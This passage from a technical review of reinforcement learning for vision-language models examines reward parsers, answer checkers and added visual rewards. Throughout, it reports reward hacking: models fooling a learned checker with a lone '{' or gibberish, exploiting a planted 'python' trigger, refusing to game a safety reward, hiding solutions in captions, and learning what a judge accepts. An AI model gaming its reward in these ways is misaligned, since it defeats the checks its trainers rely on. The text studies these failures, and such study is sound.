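There is only very weak evidence that the most faithful parser makes the worst reward. The accuracies come from 50 problems and one training run per parser, so the fall from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven answers. An unpaired 95% interval for this change runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 5. The table also covers only responses in which the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled its responses, as it did in training, accuracy measured by the last-number parser rose with all three rewards, and the last-number reward came second.

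The runs show how a parser can inflate apparent progress. With the strict parser as the reward, the measured score rose from 10% to 27%, but most of the increase came from the model learning to write the tags. The share of tagged responses rose from 42% to 89%, while accuracy among those responses rose only from about 24% to 30%.

### Where an answer check leaves room

A program that compares one extracted answer with a reference is fairly hard to exploit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when such programs accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. They more often err by rejecting correct answers, and on average they accept 86 to 93% of them. These rejections mostly slow learning or teach the model to write answers in the form the checker accepts.

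A loose parser makes exploitation much easier. In the test bed, the lenient parser accepted 192 of the 500 responses, and 57 of those had a wrong final answer. A model could exploit it by mentioning every plausible number. There was slight evidence of this when the lenient parser served as the reward, because the score it gave rose by 12 points while accuracy by the last number rose by 8. Mistakes in stricter checkers can be harder to notice. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

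Replacing the fixed rules with a language model can make the problem worse. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model fine-tuned to check mathematics answers performed well on a fixed test. But the model being trained learned to fool it with a single symbol such as "{" or long strings of gibberish, and accuracy then collapsed. A rule-based checker stayed stable in the same experiment.

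A model learns to exploit a loophole only if it produces the exploit by chance often enough for training to reinforce it, and only if the exploit is reliably rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic experiments in which researchers planted false acceptances. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in clean training. Another planted trigger was rewarded only half the time, and the model did not exploit it.

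*Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) describes a flawed scoring rule that did little harm in a visual task. Qwen2.5-VL-3B learned to click on items on a computer screen and earned a reward if the click landed inside the target's box. Landing in the box doesn't always match what the click does. But rewarding the click's real outcome instead gave no consistent advantage over three training runs, and the paper concludes that the box rule's errors averaged out like random noise.

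Partial credit is risky mainly when a model can hedge. A detection model can submit several boxes and get credit for the best ones, and a long answer can get credit for the words it shares with the reference answer. Shen and colleagues asked for exactly one box and scored it by its overlap with the true one. This reward was just as gradual, but it needed no correction because the model had to commit to one answer.

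A model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question even if the scoring is perfect. Reducing lucky guesses requires different questions, such as ones without options. Accepting a response that names several options is a flaw in the scoring rule, which a stricter parser fixes.

The same distinction applies to some behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) uses the term for medical multiple-choice models that give the answer immediately or ignore the required structure. A format rule can forbid both behaviours, but the answer check is still right to accept a correct option.

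An exact answer check also can't distinguish a sound explanation from an unsound one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this with written policies that a program could check completely. Given a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a checker that looked only at the outcome picked the wrong one 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) found that training multimodal models with answer-only rewards worsened mismatches between their reasoning and their answers.

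## Are smaller models more prone to shortcuts?

Small models exploit a flawed scoring rule more often than large ones. Yet when researchers blank out the training images, a 7B model keeps a larger share of its normal gain than a 3B model does, which seems to suggest that the larger model is more prone to shortcuts. The results are compatible because the first counts bad responses, while the second compares the gains from training with normal and blank images.

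### Flawed scoring rules

Yao and colleagues ran their safety experiment on Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. The table shows what share of responses to the 320 unambiguous test questions their judge model labelled as reward hacking.

| What the reward checked | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Refusals and words shared with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
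| The same, plus naming visible objects | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Under the refusal-only rule, the rate fell by 24 points between 2B and 32B (95% interval roughly 17 to 31 points). Almost all of the fall came by 8B, since the 8B and 32B models differ by only two or three responses. Adding the reference answer to the rule puts the 2B model's rate between the refusal-only rates of the 4B and 8B models.

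Part of the trend is probably due to the larger models being better to begin with. The refusal-only rule favours refusing when a model is unsure, and a larger model that can tell risky questions from benign ones will be unsure less often. The 2B model may also have been handicapped, because it was the only one whose weights were compressed to 4 bits during supervised fine-tuning.

Training with the refusal-only rule lowered the average score on the judge's 0-to-10 scale by 0.98 points at 2B and 0.64 points at 32B. This drop was about a third smaller at 32B, while the hacking rate was less than half as high. Even at 32B, the judge scored the trained model's response below the original one on 54.9% of the questions.

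### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues also compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO, using a reward designed to be exploited. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with deductions for long responses. The score did not depend on whether the question was risky. The table shows hacking rates on 500 test questions.

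| Algorithm | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |

(For GRPO and RLOO, the table gives the range over all three sizes.)

GRPO was clearly the most resistant to shortcuts at 2B, where DAPO did about as badly as RLOO. At 4B and 8B, DAPO and GRPO were close. DAPO had the lowest shortcut rate at 8B, but with 500 questions, a difference of up to about six points could be due to chance.

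Only DAPO clearly improved with size. With RLOO, the judge scored 79.5% of the 2B model's responses to benign questions lower than before training, and 86.1% of the 8B model's. Larger models therefore don't resist every flawed reward. Recognizing a benign question earns points under the refusal-only rule but nothing under this reward. RLOO's nearly constant rate may also be a ceiling, since a model that always refuses fails only on the benign questions.

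Yao and colleagues explain GRPO's resistance by its division by the standard deviation, which shrinks extreme rewards. RLOO instead subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and leaves the difference at its full size:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other rewards

Suppose one of eight responses uses the exact sentence and receives a reward of 5, while the other seven receive −1. RLOO gives the first response an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6 and each of the others −0.86. GRPO gives +2.65 and −0.38. Because there are only two reward levels, GRPO would give the same advantages if the higher reward were 500 instead of 5.

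The arithmetic makes the explanation plausible, but Yao and colleagues did not test it by changing one component at a time. In this example, every RLOO advantage is 2.3 times the GRPO one, and common optimizers such as Adam cancel much of a uniform difference in scale. The RLOO runs also included the KL penalty in the reward, which could have affected the result. Dividing RLOO's advantages by the standard deviation, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation directly.

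The explanation for DAPO is weaker. DAPO can set separate limits on how far a token's probability may rise and fall, and Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models, unlike small ones, can keep their responses varied under these limits. But they list a single clipping range of 0.2 for DAPO, so it is unclear whether the two limits differed in these runs.

### The share of the gain that needs no training images

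Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues give the blind share for both 3B and 7B models. The table shows gains in percentage points, with normal training first and blind training second.

| Experiment | 3B gains | 3B share | 7B gains | 7B share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Geometry3K | 23.8 / 12.5 | 0.52 | 24.8 / 19.3 | 0.78 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Geometry3K | 5.0 / 2.5 | 0.50 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 0.86 |
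| Zhang and colleagues, MMR1-V0 | 8.5 / 7.1 | 0.83 | 4.4 / 3.9 | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CLEVR | 3.5 / 2.5 | 0.72 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 1.42 |

The share rises in every row, but for different reasons. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, normal training helped both sizes about equally, and blind training helped the larger model more. The 95% interval for the 7B share, 0.64 to 0.92, covers uncertainty about the test questions but not about the training run, because each condition had only one 7B run. The three 3B seeds gave shares of 0.55, 0.54 and 0.48, all below that interval.

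In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, blind training added fewer points at 7B than at 3B on all three datasets. The blind gain rose as a share of the normal training gain only because the normal gain shrank even more. Dividing by such small gains makes the 7B shares unreliable. On Geometry3K, an error of up to half a point in either direction in the blind gain would put the share anywhere from 0.67 to 1.05 at 7B, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 at 3B.

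The choice of test can matter more than model size. After the format reward had passed 90%, Xiang and colleagues' 7B model had a blind share of 0.90 on MMK12 but only 0.41 on MathVerse. Their 4B model had blind shares above 1 on SeePhys Pro, but it belongs to a newer generation, so comparing it with the 7B model doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Why both trends can hold

Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models produce more correct answers without the picture and also learn more from those answers. On Geometry3K with blank images, their 7B model's accuracy rose from 9.7% to 14.1%, and their 3B model's rose from 7.6% to 10.4%. The difference in starting accuracy is about 13 questions, which could be chance. Ye and colleagues found the reverse, with 8.0% at 7B and 9.0% at 3B.

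The results of Ye and colleagues do support the other half of the argument. When they used gray canvases at test as well as in training, blind training added 5.2 points at 7B and only 1.4 at 3B. The larger model therefore learned more that helps it answer from the text alone. But those 5.2 points are only about a quarter of the 19.3 it gained from blind training when tested with real images, so most of that gain also required the diagram.

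Better reading of diagrams could explain much of the rest. Suppose a model must read a diagram correctly and then calculate correctly, and that blind training improves only the calculation, from 40% to 65% at both sizes. Training with real images improves the calculation by the same amount and also improves reading:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy before training | 50% | 80% |
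| Reading accuracy after normal training | 70% | 85% |
| Score before training | 20% | 32% |
| Score after blind training | 32.5% | 52% |
| Score after normal training | 45.5% | 55.3% |
| Blind share | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The larger model has a much higher blind share even though it takes no shortcut and reads diagrams better throughout. It gains more from better calculation because it more often has the right numbers, and it has less left to learn about reading. The numbers in this comparison are invented, but Ye and colleagues' untrained 7B model did read plots much better than the 3B model, solving 67.3% of the counterfactual pairs with a marked point, compared with 32.0%.

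*EGM* (2026), which trains small models to locate objects from descriptions, proposes that small models fall behind larger ones with the same image encoder mainly because they understand the text less well. The larger models' advantage therefore need not come from better visual perception.

A larger language model does not necessarily guess better without the image, either. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected one frozen image encoder to frozen Qwen3 text models of four sizes and trained only the small projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, accuracy with images rose from 31.9% at 4B to 45.3% at 14B and was 43.4% at 32B, while accuracy without images stayed flat. They tested finished models, so the result doesn't rule out that a larger model would gain more from training without images.

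### Learning to locate points at 3B and 7B

After geometry training with real images, Ye and colleagues' 7B model solved 3.5 percentage points more of the pairs about a named point (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). On a second set of pairs, the gain was 3.8 points. The 3B model gained 1.8 points (interval −0.7 to 4.4), so the evidence of improvement is reliable only for the larger model.

The two gains differ by 1.7 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to 5.1, so they do not establish that the larger model improved more. The difference between training with real images and blind training was larger at 3B (4.6 points) than at 7B (2.3 points), because blind training lowered the 3B model's score.

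Small models can also learn a visual skill well when the reward requires it. Ye and colleagues trained both model sizes for 30 steps on their relation-only coordinate questions. The table shows accuracy on new plots before and after training.

| Points in the plot | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.0% → 86.5% | 66.0% → 96.5% |
| 12 | 26.0% → 73.0% | 57.5% → 89.0% |
| 20 (not used in training) | 24.5% → 54.5% | 47.0% → 80.0% |

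The 3B model gained more points than the 7B model on the two training densities and almost as many on the third. It started lower and needed 30 steps to get about as far on the training densities as the 7B model had in 10. There was only one 3B run, but the gains are too large for ordinary variation between seeds to explain.

### Why small models stall on hard questions

The 3B model could learn from these plots because it was already right about a quarter to a third of the time. On harder questions, a small model may almost never find the right answer, so in most groups every response is wrong and gets the same accuracy reward, leaving no difference to learn from. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Curr-ReFT*, call this a training bottleneck and describe models that barely change, settle early on poor strategies and keep producing similar low-quality responses.

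Their remedy is a curriculum that makes the same kind of task harder in three stages. For example, the model first checks whether a given box surrounds the man in brown trousers, then chooses the right box from four, and finally writes the coordinates itself. If a question has several correct options, naming only some of them earns 0.2 points.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on mathematics, object detection and classification. For each version of the reinforcement learning, the table gives accuracy on test questions similar to the training data, then accuracy on a different dataset.

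| Training | Mathematics | Detection | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions only | 78.8 / 74.1% | 88.3 / 64.2% | 62.9 / 93.8% |
| All three formats mixed | 77.8 / 75.4% | 85.6 / 67.1% | 61.8 / 94.6% |
| Hardest format first | 72.4 / 72.4% | 80.2 / 66.1% | 60.9 / 94.3% |
| Easiest format first | 82.8 / 78.4% | 90.6 / 67.1% | 66.8 / 96.6% |

Starting with the easiest format gave the best score in every column, tied once with the mixed version. The comparison with mixed formats is the most useful, because both versions include all three kinds of question. The reversed version ends with yes/no questions, so it may do badly partly because the model has just practised the wrong answer format. (The untrained model's scores differ between the paper's tables, from 40.8% to 17.8% for mathematics on the different dataset, so the gains from before training are less reliable.)

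The curriculum produces more feedback but makes guessing easier, since a model that ignores the image is right on half of a balanced set of yes/no questions. If the wording of the questions predicts the answer, the model could learn a shortcut in the easy stage before it reaches the open-ended questions. Deng and colleagues did not train or test without images, so their results show that the curriculum raises accuracy, but not whether it improves the model's use of the image. They warn that the early formats may lead to shorter or less varied answers later.

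It is also unclear whether small models need the curriculum more than larger ones. Deng and colleagues trained InternVL2.5 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with the curriculum, then with supervised training on selected responses. Average scores over the six tests rose by 8.3 points for the smaller model and 8.1 points for the larger one. Those experiments did not include ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison.

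### Mostly one model family

All the training results above come from models built on Qwen, except the InternVL2.5 runs. The two opposing trends also come from different generations of Qwen. Yao and colleagues measured hacking in Qwen3-VL, while the 3B and 7B blind shares come from Qwen2.5-VL. Measuring both in the same models would show whether the sizes that exploit a bad rule least also gain most without images.

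Tests of finished models suggest that size trends can differ between families. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tests models on software diagrams whose arrows contradict general knowledge. On one set of diagrams, larger Qwen3 models tended to do better, while larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On another set, most of the larger open models scored below the 2B versions.

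## Which additions to the reward make a model use the image?

Since 2025, researchers have added to the training signal to try to make models rely less on lucky guesses. They have rewarded useful descriptions of the image, favoured responses that depend on it, checked what the model perceives, and rewarded helpful close-ups. Average benchmark scores rose in all the experiments below, but most of the evidence that the models used the image more is indirect.

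### Rewarding a description

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe the image before reasoning about it. Each response contains a caption, a chain of reasoning and an answer, all in separate tags. The language part of the same model then tries to answer the question from the caption alone. The reward is

R = a + f + 0.1c

where a is 1 if the final answer is correct, f is 1 if the format is right, and c is 1 if the answer obtained from the caption is correct. Each is otherwise 0.

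Suppose each of the five responses to the triangle problem begins with a caption stating what the response then assumes, and the model makes no mistakes when it answers from the caption.

| Response | Caption | Final answer | c | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Angles of 65° and 55° | 60° | 1 | 2.1 | +1.22 |
| B | An equilateral triangle (invented) | 60° | 1 | 2.1 | +1.22 |
| C | Angles of 65° and 55° | 50° | 1 | 1.1 | −0.69 |
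| D | Angles of 85° and 55° (misread) | 40° | 0 | 1.0 | −0.88 |
| E | x is a right angle (invented) | 90° | 0 | 1.0 | −0.88 |

Response C, which read the diagram correctly but made a subtraction error, now has a slightly smaller penalty than E, which guessed wildly. But B still earns as much for an invented caption as A does for reading the diagram, because the caption reward checks whether a caption leads to the right answer without comparing it with the image. Over many prompts, invented captions should fail more often than accurate ones, but so should guesses under an accuracy reward.

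A caption can also contain the solution. When Xia and colleagues used a weak KL penalty (a weight of 0.008), the model wrote a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. They try to prevent this in the caption check by prompting the model to reply "Hacking Sample" if the caption contains explanations or conclusions. With a constant weight of 0.04, responses instead became extremely long and meaningless. Lowering the weight gradually from 0.04 to zero avoided both problems.

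The next table separates the effect of writing a caption from the effect of rewarding it. For the two mathematics benchmarks, the researchers trained the model on questions about charts, and for the other two, on questions about everyday scenes.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| With captions | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
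| With captions and caption reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

On average, writing captions added 3.9 points and rewarding them added another 2.1. The gain also depended on the changing KL weight. With a constant weight of 0.04, which the GRPO run used, the full method beat GRPO by only 1.9 points on MathVista and 1.1 on MathVision. These are all benchmark accuracies, so they do not show whether the model relied more on the image.

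Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use a similar check but keep the two rewards apart. The model first writes a description that should contain everything needed to answer, then reasons and answers. In a second pass, it answers from the question and the description alone. Training computes one advantage for each pass:

A_answer = (r_answer − mean) / std

A_visual = (r_visual − mean) / std

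The two advantages then contribute equally to the update. This way, a good description followed by an arithmetic mistake doesn't get a single mixed score.

However, it is unclear how well this trains the model to describe the image. The published formulas apply the visual advantage to the tokens of the second pass, where the model reasons from text. If the code does the same, the extra reward mainly trains the model to reason from descriptions, and only indirectly to write better ones.

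Li and colleagues tested image use with a "language shortcut rate". This is the share of all responses in which the final answer is correct but a judge model, Gemini-2.5-flash, cannot reach that answer from the description. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the extra reward lowered the rate from 9.1% to 8.4% at 3B and left it at 8.7% at 7B. (These averages come from the published figures for each benchmark. The paper's own averages are slightly different and show a small improvement at both sizes.)

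The measure also counts a response as a shortcut if the model used the image but described it too briefly. Training that rewards complete descriptions could therefore lower the shortcut rate without changing how the model finds its answers. A better test is ViLP, which pairs each question with some images that match common expectations and others that the model must look at to answer correctly. The 7B model scored 52.6% on it, compared with 51.3% after answer-only training.

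### Rewarding responses that depend on the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, keep the accuracy reward and change the objective that training maximizes. Their method, PAPO, computes the probability of each response twice, once with the intact image and once with about 60% of its patches blacked out at random. The objective is

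J = J_GRPO + γ·KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁H(π) − η₂H(π_mask)

where π is the model with the intact image and π_mask is the same model with the masked one. The KL term grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. H is entropy, and the last two terms, which some of the runs omit, discourage the model from raising the KL term by writing at random.

PAPO estimates the KL term from the ratio s between the probabilities with the intact and masked images:

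s − log s − 1

If a response has probability 0.8 with the intact image and 0.2 with the masked one, s is 4 and the estimate is 1.61. If the probability is the same both times, the estimate is 0.

The KL term does not depend on whether the answer is correct. It rewards the model even when the image makes a response less likely. For example, probabilities of 0.2 with the intact image and 0.8 with the masked one give an estimate of 0.64. A model can therefore increase the term by becoming unstable. The shuffling penalty in Xu's video experiment had a similar weakness, because answers could change without becoming more accurate.

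Wang and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they gave the KL term too much weight. With that weight, γ, at 0.04, the 3B model's average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. At 7B, a weight of 0.02 was enough to cause collapse when the entropy terms were missing. The collapsed model mixed unrelated text into its reasoning. Blacking out the entire image brought on collapse sooner.

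Some of PAPO's reported gains come from more stable training. The largest, 8.2 points, is relative to a 7B model whose training with DAPO had collapsed. Adding an ordinary entropy penalty to DAPO recovered 7.3 of those points, so the rest of PAPO added only 0.9. Another comparison removed the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point:

| Average accuracy | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
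| GRPO | 47.9% | 58.8% |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| PAPO without the reference penalty | 53.2% | 61.5% |

Without that penalty, PAPO was 3 points better than GRPO at 3B but only 0.2 better at 7B. With the penalty, PAPO gained 2.9 points at 7B, but about three fifths of that gain came from one counting benchmark.

Wang and colleagues sorted 200 errors of the GRPO-trained 3B model by hand and attributed 67% to perception. PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. It also correctly answered 41% of 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. The 41% probably overstates the improvement, because the models sampled their answers at random and the GRPO model would also have got some of these questions right on another attempt.

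### Checking what the model perceives

Another option is to test perception directly, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) do with PEARL, the method presented in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*. (They are not the group that ran the blank-image experiments.) GPT-4.1 turns each training problem into a checklist of short questions about the image, such as how large a marked angle is. The model answers the checklist five times without writing any reasoning, and p is the average share of correct answers.

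If p is 0, training skips the reasoning part of the problem. Otherwise it reduces the reasoning advantages and adds the checklist as a second task:

J = J_GRPO(min(p, 0.5)·A_reasoning) + 0.1·J_GRPO(A_checklist)

In the triangle example, suppose the model answers 60% of the checklist correctly. Responses A and B then both have an advantage of 0.5 × 1.22, or 0.61. The multiplier depends on how well the model usually reads this diagram, and is the same for every response to the problem. It prevents training from reinforcing guesses about images the model cannot read at all, but on other images a guess gets the same multiplier as a careful reading. The separate checklist task does reward correct perception.

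Some checklist questions may not require the image either. GPT-4.1's instructions allow it to use facts stated in the original question and to work backwards from the answer. Testing the checklist with blank images would show how many of its questions the model can answer from text alone.

At 7B, adding the checklist raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 45.8%. Filtering training examples less strictly and removing the KL penalty raised it to 46.7%, and skipping and reweighting problems raised it to 47.9%. A longer checklist based on detailed captions did worse, at 45.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking questions close to the original problem matters more than covering the whole image.

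On We-Math, GRPO reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors almost unchanged, while PEARL reduced both. On a version of MathVerse that puts all the text inside the image, PEARL beat GRPO by 5.6 points with the 3B model and 4.4 points with the 7B model. These problems require the image, but the gain could come from reading the text, interpreting the diagram or calculating more accurately.

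Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, check the claims in the response itself. They trained a process reward model, a model that evaluates intermediate steps, on examples annotated by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Their model, Perceval, compares the response's claims with the image and lists the phrases it considers false. Training then lowers the advantage of the tokens in those phrases:

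A′ = A − αm|A|

Here m is 1 for a token in a listed phrase and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.1. If Perceval lists response B's false claim that the triangle is equilateral, the advantage of that phrase falls from +1.22 to +1.10. The update still reinforces the claim because the answer was correct. Raising α to its maximum of 1 would only reduce that advantage to zero. The advantage of a false claim in response D would fall from −0.82 to −0.90.

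A stronger penalty lowered accuracy on V-Star, a test of finding small details in 191 large images. The 3B model scored 80.1% with GRPO, 83.3% with α at 0.1 and 78.5% with α at 0.3. Compared with GRPO, that is six more correct answers at 0.1 and three fewer at 0.3. Min and colleagues suggest that a large penalty also discourages harmless words inside the listed phrases.

During training, the share of responses in which Perceval found false claims declined and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that the model had not learned to get false claims past Perceval. But the share could also fall and level off if the model made fewer claims about the image or made errors that Perceval misses. A different model or human annotators would have to check the responses to rule out these explanations.

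### Paying for close-ups that helped

Some vision-language models can crop and enlarge part of an image while they reason. A correct answer after a crop does not show that the crop helped. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, therefore propose CounterCredit, which measures the probability of the correct answer under three conditions: answering immediately (U_now), after the real crop (U_real), and after random patches of the same size (U_random, averaged over three patches). It then computes

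D = U_real − U_now

E = U_real − U_random

q = min(D, E)

D measures whether the model needed to look, and E measures whether it used what the crop contained. Three invented cases show why both are necessary:

| Case | U_now | U_random | U_real | D | E | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop supplies the missing detail | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model already knew the answer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
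| Any patch would have helped as much | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the final answer is correct, each crop with q above a small threshold adds a bonus that increases with q, up to a total of 0.7 per response. All other crops reduce the reward by 0.05 each. A response can contain at most six crops, so a correct response always receives at least 0.7, while a wrong one never receives more than 0, however well the model chooses its crops.

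These runs all started from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B checkpoint, which had already learned to crop, and used the same prompts and training budget. A "spurious" crop is one whose q is at or below the threshold. The last two columns refer to V-Star.

| Training | Average over seven benchmarks | Crops per question | Spurious crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.0% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
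| Accuracy reward | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Bonus based on E only | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Bonus based on D only | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| CounterCredit | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The reward targets spurious crops, so the drop in the last column is expected. Peng and colleagues also ran a test that does not use the reward's formula. They stopped each model at its first crop on V-Star and asked for an answer. For the CounterCredit model, the real crop raised accuracy by 6.8 points compared with answering immediately and by 11.0 points compared with a random patch. For the other two models, these differences ranged from −1.1 to 1.7 points.

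This is the most direct evidence from these methods that the added reward increased the use of visual information. The advantage over accuracy-only training was also largest, at 15.8 points, on the third of questions with the smallest objects, where a close-up should help most. However, CounterCredit applies only to crops, because a random patch is a suitable substitute for a crop. It does not measure how well the model uses the full image, which remains available throughout.

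### Comparing the gains

The next table shows average accuracy with an accuracy-only reward and with each addition. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only the two figures in the same cell can be compared.

| Method | 3B | 7B | Evidence on image use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary-R1 | 53.8 → 61.2 | – | Accuracy only |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.1 → 48.8 | 50.7 → 52.2 | Sufficiency of descriptions; ViLP |
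| PAPO | 47.9 → 49.9 | 58.8 → 61.7 | Errors sorted by hand; attention to the image |
| PEARL | 34.8 → 39.8 | 44.2 → 47.9 | Errors sorted by type |
| Perceval | 58.2 → 59.8 | 62.6 → 63.7 | False claims found by Perceval itself |
| CounterCredit | – | 68.9 → 76.1 | Real crops replaced by random patches |

(PAPO also raised the average of a 2B Qwen3-VL model from 46.8% to 49.3%.)

Gains that developers measured for their own methods did not always appear in other researchers' tests. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods with their own GRPO runs on six benchmarks. At 3B, Visionary-R1 scored 33.6%, below GRPO's 34.8%, while the GRPO version of PAPO scored 36.0% and Vision-SR1 37.2%. At 7B, Vision-SR1 scored 42.1%, below GRPO's 44.2%, while PAPO scored 45.8%. Visionary-R1 and Vision-SR1 were trained on different datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their rewards, but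 it does show that a gain can depend on the data and the tests.

Counterfactual pairs would be a stronger test of image use for all of these methods, and blind controls would show whether the gains depend on the training images.

### When the checker is unreliable

Checks on visual evidence can also introduce new loopholes. Yao and colleagues added one to the safety reward that already gave credit for words shared with a reference answer. A large model first listed visible objects and other details for each training image, about 19 per image. The added term was

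0.75√v − 1.6u

where v is the share of the listed items that the response mentions and u is the share of its content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. A response could earn credit by naming objects that had nothing to do with the question. It could also lose credit for a true observation that the list happened to omit.

The earlier comparison of model sizes showed slightly higher hacking rates with this term at every size. At 2B, the rate was 27.7% with the term and 25.5% without it, a difference of about seven responses (unpaired 95% interval from −4.6 to +9.0 points). A small harmful effect is plausible, but the 2B result alone is weak evidence for it.

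On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judge model that checked the response's main claims against the image. The share of responses labelled as hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and does harm otherwise.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the verifier, because the task changed at the same time. The keyword check might also have helped on charts, or the judge might have failed on safety questions. On charts, Qwen3-VL-235B was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. Running both verifiers on both tasks, with a different model or people assessing the results, would separate these explanations.

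A judge that receives the image may not use it. Research from March 2025 found that learned multimodal reward models can rely on text-only cues. Such a judge could reward a plausible description of the wrong image, in which case the judge would be taking the shortcut instead of the trained model. Swapping the image while keeping the response fixed would reveal this, because a specific visual claim should score lower when the new image contradicts it.

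Adding more terms can also make training unstable. In an experiment from June 2026, a six-part reward destabilized the training of a 4B model, while training with a simple reward stayed stable. GRPO's normalization may be one source of instability, because it can cancel the small weight given to a minor term. If all the responses in a group are correct and well formatted, and only one has an inadequate caption, Visionary-R1's caption reward alone determines the update, however small its weight.

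CounterCredit avoids this by normalizing only the accuracy reward and leaving the crop rewards at their original scale. When Peng and colleagues normalized the combined reward instead, average accuracy fell to 64.5%, slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning. That run also lacked a lower limit on the standard deviation, so the combined normalization may not be the only cause. Changing the training questions avoids having to balance several rewards, because the accuracy reward can stay as it is.

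## Can better training questions make an accuracy reward sufficient?

An accuracy reward favours models that look at the image only when looking earns more reward than guessing. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the reward and changed the questions. Their 7B model learned to find unnamed points in crowded plots, and training on the same questions without the images taught it almost none of this skill. However, these plots are artificial, and the evidence from photographs and video is weaker.

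### Questions that need the image and are learnable

Ye and colleagues propose two conditions for a good training question. A correct answer should require visual evidence, and the model should get the answer right sometimes but not always, so that the reward has something to reinforce.

To measure the first condition, they sampled 16 responses to each question with its image and 16 without it, all from the untrained 7B model. If b is the share of correct responses with the image and q the share without it, the benefit of the image is

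Δq = b − q

If the model answers a question correctly 5 times out of 16 with the image and never without it, Δq is 0.31. Δq is also 0.31 if the model is right 15 times out of 16 with the image and 10 times without it, but in that case it can earn most of the reward without looking at the image. Δq is therefore informative only alongside q itself.

For the second condition, they use the formula given earlier for the chance that a group of five has both right and wrong answers, 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the chance that a single response is right. The result is about 0.41 when p is 0.1, but only about 0.015 when p is 0.003. The lower value of p is close to the model's accuracy when it has to answer the new questions without their images, where 133 of 46,080 responses were correct.

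On 92.9% of the new questions, the model answered correctly more often with the image than without it and gave both right and wrong answers across its 16 responses with the image. Ye and colleagues used these measurements to describe the questions, not to filter them.

A positive Δq shows that the untrained model already benefits from the image, but not that the task requires it. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) reports that untrained models did no better than chance at putting two pieces of a picture in order. Their Δq would have been about zero, but after training they solved these puzzles almost perfectly. Guesses were right half the time, which gave training correct answers to reinforce, and the text contained no clue to the order. Δq can also overstate the need for the image, because a question set may contain textual patterns that the model has yet to learn. A blind training run can reveal those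 patterns.

### How the coordinate scenes make guessing fail

In the K8 scene described earlier, the lowest point moves between the two versions of the picture, so the same question has two answers, −1 and 6. Each version is a separate training prompt with its own group of five responses. Suppose a model ignores the picture and answers −1 half the time and 6 the other half. Training on the first version makes −1 more likely, and training on the second makes 6 more likely. The text is identical, so the two updates roughly cancel. A model that ignores the picture can't average more than 50% on this pair, and it would do far worse over the whole set, where the answer to the same wording can be any of 14 coordinates.

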